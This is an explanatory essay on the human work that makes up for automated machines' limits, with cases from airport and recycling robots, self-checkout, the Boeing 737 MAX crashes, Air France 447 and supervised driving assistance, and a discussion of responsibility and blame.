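# How people make up for the limits of machines, and the ethical problems this creates

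## What it means for people to make up for a machine

Many automatic machines work well only because people help them. Cashiers clear errors at self-checkout tills, and programmers review AI-written code before anyone runs it. Employers and makers seldom count this help as part of the machine, and the people who give it may not have been trained for it or had any say in it. Engineering psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have written about this help since at least the early 1980s. They ask practical questions, such as whether a person can do the work the machine leaves over, and ethical ones, such as who bears the burden of helping and who takes the blame when the help is not enough.

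### Robots in an airport and a recycling plant

For *Patchwork* (2023), Fox, Shorey and colleagues observed and interviewed workers during the COVID-19 pandemic at an airport in the US mid-Atlantic region and a recycling plant in the South. Both sites had brought in robots to handle dirt and waste.

In March 2020 the airport received four free self-driving floor scrubbers, each with an ultraviolet lamp to disinfect the floor. In return the maker, which *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) gives the invented name Northfield Robotics, used the terminals to try out early versions of its software. The company expected the robots to fit into the cleaners' routines and reduce their work. Kang and Fox, who spent 20 months on the site and held workshops with sixteen of the janitors, found that the robots created new work. The robots followed a mapped route and needed quiet, unchanging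 floors. A new sign in the way could stop one. When travellers walked past on both sides, a robot would jerk back and forth, sometimes even after they had gone. Sudden halts spilled water ("it's not little dribbles," one janitor told them), so somebody had to find the robot, mop up and restart it. Another janitor complained that this added ten minutes to her routine. Some of the staff took the scrubbing parts off a robot and emptied its water tank, which let it keep moving and shining its lamp, but it no longer picked up dirt.

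These machines were far better suited to an empty building at night, but airport administrators kept them on the day shift even as passengers returned. Many janitors concluded that the machines were there for show.

At the recycling plant, two robots scanned the passing waste and used suction to pick out high-density polyethylene, the valuable plastic in milk jugs and detergent bottles. They were meant to work alone, but a human sorter stood beside their cage nearly all the time and collected what they dropped or missed, according to *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them* (2023), an article from the Moody College of Communication at the University of Texas at Austin, where two of the researchers worked. The sorters, almost all Latina women, had worked out a system of checking the robots every ten minutes and had built their own tools for freeing trash that got stuck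 in the plant's machinery and broke its conveyor belts. *Discarded Labor* (Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, adds that machine trouble of all kinds delayed the plant so much that it ran about one extra day a month to catch up.

Fox and colleagues call this labour patchwork, meaning human effort that fills the gap between what an AI system supposedly does and what it actually does. *Patchwork* describes workers calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines for as long as they ran, not just during a settling-in period.

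The evidence comes from only two sites, in unusual years. The airport had furloughed most of its 79 janitors, at one point keeping about ten, so it is hard to tell how much of the burden came from the robots and how much from missing colleagues. Observation and interviews can show that patchwork exists and what it consists of, but not whether the robots saved more labour than they took. The machines have also improved since. The manufacturer AMP told Fortune (2025) that its sorting systems consistently recover more than 90 percent of reusable material, and the waste company WM told Resource Recycling (2025) that AI sorting, now in nearly three dozen of its plants, had nearly doubled their output. Both companies' figures measure material, not the labour of the people beside the belt. Floor robots have a more mixed record. ISSA's *Autonomous Cleaning Needs More Than Autonomous Machines*, an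 article from the cleaning industry's trade association, describes many sitting unused in closets because buyers had not first worked out what they needed a robot for. One of the patchwork researchers argues in Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) that designers keep presenting such work as transitional while the problems behind it persist, though whether any of those problems is permanent is a separate dispute.

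### Five kinds of compensating work

The airport robots were brittle, meaning that they tended to work well in expected conditions and fail abruptly outside them. The conditions in which a system performs reliably are its operating limits, which engineers call its competence envelope. The floor scrubbers worked reliably on a mapped floor with few people on it, but not on a concourse at boarding time. Compensating work is whatever people do to keep a machine with such limits useful or safe. Patchwork is the compensating work people do when AI is introduced into a workplace, but drivers, patients and shoppers do compensating work too.

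A supermarket self-checkout shows several ways people make up for a machine. Watching means looking for signs of trouble, as when one attendant keeps an eye on half a dozen tills. Correcting means fixing a wrong result while the machine carries on, as when the attendant deletes an item that a shopper has scanned twice. Rescuing means taking over when the machine has stopped or is about to do harm, as when a cashier releases a till that has locked up over an "unexpected item in the bagging area".

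Explaining a machine to other people is less obviously work. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024), in *Pseudo-Automation*, interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers and found that self-checkout had left them enforcing rules, often against annoyed customers. One way they kept the peace was to blame the machine aloud. Hospital nurses do something similar when they smooth things over with doctors irritated by a new alert system. Elish and Watkins call this repair work.

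The fifth kind is changing one's own behavior. Many self-checkout tills compare the weight of each bagged item with the weight recorded for its barcode, so regular shoppers learn to set things down one at a time and wait. They aren't paid for this, and few people would call it work.

Watching takes sustained attention, rescuing takes skill at short notice, and explaining takes tact. A person may be good at one and bad at another, which is easy to forget when a manager speaks of having "a human in the loop".

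Moradi and colleagues also noticed that work became more strenuous for the remaining cashiers. Customers with simple purchases had gone over to the machines, leaving the cashiers with the difficult ones.

### Why automating the easy parts makes the rest harder

Four decades earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained the general form of that problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from flight decks. She describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be specified in advance and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody has put these remaining tasks together to form a sensible job for a person. They usually consist of monitoring the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, taking over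 or calling someone more experienced.

Taking over requires the skill of controlling the process by hand, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. After a long period of only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If the output then swings back and forth, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own control. By the time they take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the situation calls for more skill than usual.

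Knowledge decays along with manual skill. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They do not retain what they are taught only in a classroom. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

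A person who takes over from a machine also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in within seconds doesn't have that time, and so decides with very little information.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance cited by Bainbridge found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must notice when an alarm has failed, and the operator is no better at that. Having operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A harder problem arises when the company installed the computer because it makes decisions better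 and faster than the operator. The operator then cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

She recommends that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or get time on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, she argues, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is past control. If a failure unfolds too quickly for any person to respond, she says designers should automate the response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She ends the discussion of training with what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training that person.

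*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument built on other people's experiments. It applies most strongly where failures are rare, sudden and dangerous. Bainbridge grants that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. The recycling sorters did too. Their robots failed so often that the women came to know every quirk, though they lacked pay and recognition. Improving a machine can leave its human backup less prepared. A more reliable robot would have spared the sorters much of the work but, over the years, taken away their ability to do the rest.

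Long stretches of good performance by a machine also affect people's judgement. They may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This differs from a lapse of attention because the person may be alert, see that the instruments disagree with the computer, and still go with the computer.

### The work that nobody sees

People also help machines in ways that are harder to notice than the work of Bainbridge's control-room operator, starting with the effort of making sense of a machine at all. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied recordings of people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The users supplied nearly all of the understanding in the exchange. The copier could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing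 a button or opening a cover, and none of their talk, hesitations or wrong guesses. The users took each new instruction on the display as a reply to what they had just done and interpreted it accordingly. The copier seemed to follow what they were doing when this assumption was right, but when it was wrong, they could continue with the wrong steps for a long time before anyone noticed.

A similar problem arose at the airport, where a shift manager whom Kang and Fox call Antoni could not find out whether the robot company's technician had attended to a fault, because the technician tended to visit on Antoni's days off. So Antoni parked the broken robot in a storage closet and laid an unused scrubber over the part that needed attention. If the scrubber had moved when he came back, he would know someone had been there. He also wanted to know when the software would change and what the robots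 would do differently afterwards, but he had to infer both. He did not complain about lacking technical detail. The technician, by contrast, told the researchers that the biggest challenge was "getting people accustomed to the equipment".

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) describes the large low-wage workforce that companies keep out of view behind many services that look automatic. These workers label the examples from which AI systems learn, handle unusual cases and fix wrong outputs. A well-known example is Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors register what customers take so that nobody has to queue. Moradi and colleagues cite a press report that about 1,000 workers in India had manually reviewed roughly 70 percent of the transactions in 2022. Amazon denied this and described the work as ordinary labelling of data for AI, which still involved people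 looking at the footage.

Later research describes working conditions. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months among platform workers in Bangladesh. The workers rented computers in cyber-cafés, followed tutorials in languages they barely knew and put up with low and unreliable pay, partly because the work carried prestige. The union CWA and the organisation TechEquity studied American data workers through 160 survey responses and 15 interviews, and found that the poor conditions familiar from the Global South were also widespread in the United States.

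Distance hides the reviewer in India, but the airport janitor works in full view. Passengers see a person with a mop and don't notice that the janitor is making up for a machine. News coverage doesn't help them notice. Spektor and colleagues examined 80 American articles on automation in airport cleaning and recycling, and found many portraits of executives but almost no direct quotations from workers.

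Unseen labour is not always unjust. Every product depends on people its users never think about, and most plumbers, for example, do not want to be watched at work. Calling such labour unjust requires a further reason, such as missing pay or a buyer misled about what the machine can do. The cases above usually include one. If nobody counts the work, buyers leave its cost out of the decision to buy the machine, and no one budgets for the training and staff that it requires.

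### When blame fits and when it does not

People usually think it is fair to blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened, knew or ought to have known what was likely to follow, and had a reasonable alternative. A reasonable alternative is one that did not demand heroism or the loss of their livelihood. Philosophers dispute the details of each condition, but on almost any view it is hard to justify blaming someone who meets none of them.

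Suppose that a traveller slips on water left by one of the airport robots. Janitors told Kang and Fox about near misses and worried a good deal about such an accident. The janitor on duty would have had little control over the water. An airport supervisor quoted by Spektor and colleagues traced it to the robots' software, which sent them through so many turns that the squeegee lost its tension, and the janitors could not alter the route. Knowledge of the robots was also patchy. Two shift managers believed that several collisions and near-collisions had come straight after software updates, but the company had told them nothing useful about the updates. Nor did the janitor have a workable alternative, since a janitor with four rounds of an assigned route to finish in eight hours could not also walk behind a robot. If the airport's managers blamed the janitor anyway, they would be using the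 janitor as what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies the social effects of automation, calls a moral crumple zone.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the image to people. Elish studies several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and argues that the human in a complex automated system can end up carrying the moral and legal responsibility for its failure despite having had little control over it. Unlike the car's crumple zone, the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation instead of people. Investigators look for the last person who touched the controls, and Elish allows that operators can end up with the responsibility by accident as well as by design.

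A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. The idea comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the traditional rule that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. That rule depends on their ability to foresee and control the machine's behaviour. If a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour changes, and its maker and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that they cannot fairly be held responsible for it, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with harms for which no one is to blame.

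Whether people are responsible for what a machine does depends largely on what they need to be able to predict. A dog's owner cannot foresee each bite but is still responsible for letting the dog off the lead near children. By the same reasoning, others can hold a company responsible for releasing a machine that it knows will behave unpredictably, whatever the machine goes on to do. This reasoning does not settle every case, because some harms come from systems that many people built and deployed with reasonable care. Still, one should look hard for a decision that someone is responsible for before concluding that no one is. At the airport, such decisions would be easy to find, since administrators chose the day shift and the maker chose when to change the software.

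The two ideas can also reinforce each other. When responsibility is hard to trace, the pressure to name someone grows, and the person standing next to the machine is the easiest to name.

### Five questions for each case

The first thing to ask about any automated system is who makes up for its limits, because the official plan may name the wrong person or nobody. That person may not even be an employee. *Data Patching* (2026), a study of people dealing with institutions that fail to share records, describes a patient who carried his own medical reports between hospitals and repeated tests so that his treatment could continue.

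People who make up for a machine may not know that others expect it of them. The janitors had assumed that Northfield's technician would look after the robots, and learned that they were expected to do it when radio calls pulled them away from their rounds.

Whether people can make up for a machine depends on their training, time and authority, as well as on the limits of attention that Bainbridge described. Antoni had more training on the robots than anyone else on the cleaning staff, but when he went through the administrators' maintenance checklist with the researchers, he circled five of its fourteen tasks as things nobody had taught him. The janitors below him encountered the robots most often, but had to radio a supervisor when one broke down. Four of them asked for an app to send a robot to a spill, which would have given them some control over a machine they were already looking after.

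It also matters who provides the money or effort and who takes the risk. The recycling sorters watched the robots and reported faults on top of their own jobs, for the same wage as before. They told the researchers they were proud of the work, and that pride should be taken seriously, but it does not make the wage fair.

The last question is who answers when the work fails. Besides any blame, somebody may owe the injured person an explanation or compensation without having done anything culpable, and somebody has to make sure that the failure does not recur. These duties can fall on different people. An airport might have to compensate a traveller who slipped, while the company that wrote the software controlled the route that left the water on the floor.

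## Airline pilots as the backup for automatic flight controls

Airline pilots are better trained to take over from a machine than almost anyone else who works with one. They practise emergencies in simulators and are allowed to switch off most of the computers' functions. Yet in October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic control repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Boeing had counted on pilots to make up for a failure of this control but had not told them it existed.

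### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated version of a much older airliner and has larger engines. Boeing found in tests that these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

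*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the original design of MCAS. The system worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, which is called trimming. But if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again five seconds after they finished trimming.

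The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one during any flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would respond to a stall that was not happening, and would do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

MCAS had also become more powerful during development, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report's tone is harsh, but it rests largely on Boeing's own emails and documents. At first MCAS could act only at high speed and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before US regulators certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds too. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabiliser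 by up to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing had already fitted a gentler MCAS to a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and gave way when the pilot pulled back on the stick. Boeing nevertheless argued to regulators that the system's success on the tanker was enough evidence for the MAX, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from older disasters.

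### Three flights with the same fault

The day before the first crash, the same Lion Air aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. A mechanic had just installed a refurbished sensor, which read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. As the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning of a stall, and it shook for the rest of the flight. His speed and altitude readings disagreed with the co-pilot's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

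A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When the captain later tried reconnecting it, the problem came back almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded several warnings but left out the shaking control column and the use of the cutout switches.

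On 29 October 2018 a new crew took off in the same aircraft, now operating as Lion Air flight 610. It had the same fault, but the crew had neither that third pilot nor a useful log entry. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered all but the last few pushes, when their corrections were not enough, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

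Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. Boeing had already sent airlines instructions about the cutout switches, and the crew used them after MCAS had acted twice. But the stabiliser was still tilted too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, so they could only adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which is very hard to turn at high speed. About half a minute before impact, they made two brief electric corrections, which suggests that they had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

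### Four seconds to respond

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would take this for a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor moves the stabiliser without a command, and would follow the memorised procedure. In line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing expected them to do so within about four seconds. It therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating did not require redundant parts, such as a second sensor feeding MCAS, so Boeing was in effect relying on the pilots to respond quickly instead.

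Boeing's simulator tests gave it reason to doubt that all pilots would respond in time. In 2012 one test pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic, because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the finding, or that MCAS used a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

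The test showed that even a professional test pilot could miss the deadline, and that a delay of a few seconds might be fatal. But because it involved so few pilots and took place during a tight turn, it cannot show how often an airline crew would be too slow.

The crews in the accidents also had a harder problem than Boeing's test pilots. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that caused it, so the tests left out the shaking control column and the warnings about speed and altitude. On the real flights, these began before MCAS activated. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered most and which checklist to follow while MCAS pushed the nose down, stopped when they trimmed, and then pushed it down again.

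There was little evidence for the four-second assumption. An international panel of regulators looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none. According to a 2016 dissertation cited by the House committee, startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled to trim against the system, another engineer wrote that he did not consider this a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up badly out of trim, which is very close to what happened on flight 610. A review meeting decided against a redesign, and Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques.

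### What Boeing left out of the manuals

In March 2016, within hours of the decision to strengthen MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave the system out of the flight manual. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal conditions. The FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether anyone had told Forkner about the redesign. One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was to let existing 737 pilots fly it without simulator training, and a prominent new flight control would have made that harder to defend.

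Every MAX was also supposed to alert its pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing knew this from August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

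A serious argument for keeping manuals short is that pilots cannot learn every piece of software on an airliner, and in an emergency they may only need to recognise the symptom and know the remedy. The pilots who reached Jakarta, for example, saved their aircraft without knowing what MCAS was. The FAA reasoned similarly when it removed the name MCAS from its emergency instructions of 7 November 2018, saying that an unfamiliar term might confuse crews.

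Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, rejected this reasoning in written answers to Congress. She argued that the signs of an MCAS failure differed markedly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that pilots who did not understand the system would take longer to identify the failure. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training. The Ethiopian crash supports that criticism, since the crew found the right switches but had never practised using them amid so many alarms.

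Pilots accept a duty to deal with failures, including some that nobody foresaw. But people at Boeing had foreseen this failure and decided that pilots would handle it. Withholding the description of MCAS was then unfair to the pilots, who could not prepare for the task or object to it, and to the passengers, whose lives depended on it.

### How the blame moved

The House committee judged that Boeing and the FAA both overemphasised the pilots' part in the Lion Air crash. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that directed crews to existing procedures, as though a competent crew already had everything it needed. Boeing did not name MCAS to its customers until 10 November, after many had asked for more information. In April 2019, after the second crash, its chief executive still suggested that the pilots had not "completely" followed procedures.

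The captain of Lion Air flight 610 had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200, though some critics pointed to the airline's reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that being startled "interferes with one's ability to quickly analyze the crisis". Boeing eventually acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' response time had been wrong, CBS News reported.

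The accident investigators found that the pilots had made some mistakes. Indonesia's final report (2019) lists nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions, the single sensor and the missing information, but also poor maintenance, the incomplete log entry and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency together. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributes the crash to MCAS. American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines near take-off power while the aircraft gained speed. The NTSB's 2019 recommendations do not settle this dispute because they do not analyse what the pilots did, as its chairman Robert Sumwalt pointed out.

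Better flying might have saved either aircraft, which is a reason to improve training. But it is a weak reason to blame the crews, because they had only partial control over the stabiliser and only minutes to understand a fault that Boeing had years to remove.

### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. Except for the training, these changes reduce what pilots have to make up for rather than improve how well they do it.

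The NTSB recommended that Boeing and other airliner manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond promptly and correctly. Where pilots might respond differently, it said, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and standards for displays that would show crews what to do first.

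Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act directed the FAA to implement the recommendation about alerts on other airliners and required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It did not replace four seconds with another number. That was sensible, because the time a crew needs depends on what else is happening in the cockpit.

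### The cases in court

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing accepted responsibility for those acts in an agreement that postponed prosecution. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, but on 29 May 2025 it made a new agreement not to prosecute.

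Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November at the government's request. Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and could choose its own compliance consultant (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025). O'Connor said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Victims' families lost their appeal in March 2026, and the appeal court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

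In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (March 2026), the Fifth Circuit attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. The pilots were unfamiliar with the changes because Boeing had not told them, but the phrase leaves out the faulty sensor and the design that let one bad reading move the stabiliser. Prosecutors took only one individual, Forkner, to trial over the MAX, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

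Civil courts have gone further towards holding the company responsible. Most families settled, but in May 2026 a jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of a 24-year-old who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations worker, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). His widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

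The Southwest Airlines pilots' union is suing Boeing, alleging that the company gave it false assurances about the 737 MAX during contract negotiations. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review a Texas ruling that lets the suit proceed, according to *Justices Reject Boeing Bid To Weigh Union's 737 Max Suit* (Brill, 2026).

### Air France 447 and the loss of skill

Unlike MCAS, which kept acting on bad data, the automation on Air France flight 447 detected bad data and handed control to the crew. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers withdrew some of their usual protection against a stall.

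According to the French investigators' final report (2012), one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but neither co-pilot ever mentioned a stall. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could then set it off again. The captain returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected and could not work out the problem either. The speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute, but the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

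The NTSB compares the Air France accident with the MAX crashes because in both cases a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the cause. But the Air France pilots knew that an autopilot could disconnect, and they had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. They lacked practice, because neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in that procedure or in flying by hand. They had little chance to learn on the job, since pilots normally have to let the autopilot hold altitude at cruising height.

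Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills when automation leaves them no chance to use them. To test this in pilots, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and handling the controls were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The study is small, but it suggests that pilots need to practise working out what is happening without the computers' help, as well as landing by hand.

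Elish uses flight 447 as an example of a moral crumple zone. She objects to treating the pilots' mistakes as the whole explanation, though she does not deny that they made them. The industry had given nearly all the flying to the automation, then faulted the pilots for being unready when it stopped. Her reading fits the MAX more closely than flight 447, where the A330 remained flyable and the crew could probably have saved it by holding a steady attitude and engine power for a minute. The crew had physical control, but their employer and its regulators had not made sure that they could use it under such conditions. That lessens the pilots' blame but does not remove their part in the accident.

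### Does the safety record justify the arrangement?

Automation has helped make flying very safe. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The figure for 1968 to 1977 was one in 350,000. Better engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training also contributed. Still, returning to flying mostly by hand would probably kill more people than it saved.

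Trained crews also rescue aircraft from failures that never make the news. Accident statistics omit these rescues, so a study of crashes alone will make pilots look like worse backups than they are. The Lion Air flight to Jakarta was one such rescue, and it is the best available evidence for the view that the later crews should have coped.

But that rescue depended on a third pilot who happened to be on board. A manufacturer cannot count on an extra person in the cockpit, or assume that the next crew will manage because one did. Nobody can tell from the average risk of flying whether a particular crew has the knowledge and practice that a designer is relying on. Boeing could have kept the benefits of automation while connecting MCAS to both sensors and describing it in the manual.

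## Drivers who must supervise a car that drives itself

Airline pilots who supervise an autopilot have years of training, a colleague beside them and, at cruising altitude, usually a few minutes to sort out a problem. Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself have an ordinary driving licence and often only two or three seconds. Carmakers have sold millions of cars that depend on this supervision, and American courts are now deciding how much the driver is at fault when the supervision fails.

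### Driver assistance and automated driving

A driver assistance system may keep the car in its lane, hold a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or brake in an emergency, but the driver remains responsible for the driving and must watch the road throughout and deal with any hazard. An automated driving system does all of the driving, including watching the road, though it may work only on certain roads or in good weather. Engineers often use a scale from the standards body SAE International, on which Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At Level 3, a person must still be available to take over when the system signals.

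A system that steers, brakes and changes lanes all the way across a city still counts as driver assistance if the driver has to notice danger. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and its older, simpler Autopilot are both driver assistance systems. Tesla's Cybercab is driverless and has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. It entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Driverless cars may have remote helpers, but nobody inside has to supervise them.

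Product names such as Autopilot and Nissan's ProPilot can add to public confusion about automated driving, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Arizona.

### Why attention falls when a system seldom fails

Bainbridge's warning about vigilance came from studies of displays on which very little happens. Roads are busier, but when a car handles the traffic correctly, drivers don't need to act, and they gradually check less. Researchers call this automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

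*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a classic experiment that shows how quickly complacency can develop. Volunteers used a simple flight simulator in 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 percent for those with the changing one. When people had only the gauges to watch, they did well with either system. So they could do the task, but they neglected it once the machine had become predictable and other work competed for their attention.

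Victor and colleagues tested how drivers respond to a danger they are already looking at (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). On a test track, people supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable. After 30 minutes, the car in front pulled out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Although reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of the 76 hit the object while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits to them beforehand did not prevent this. Some may have trusted the car more in a staged test than they would on a motorway, but the result suggests that drivers must realise in time that the car will not brake, as well as watch the road.

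### What the software did in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its experimental driving system in a Volvo XC90 on an 11-mile loop in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

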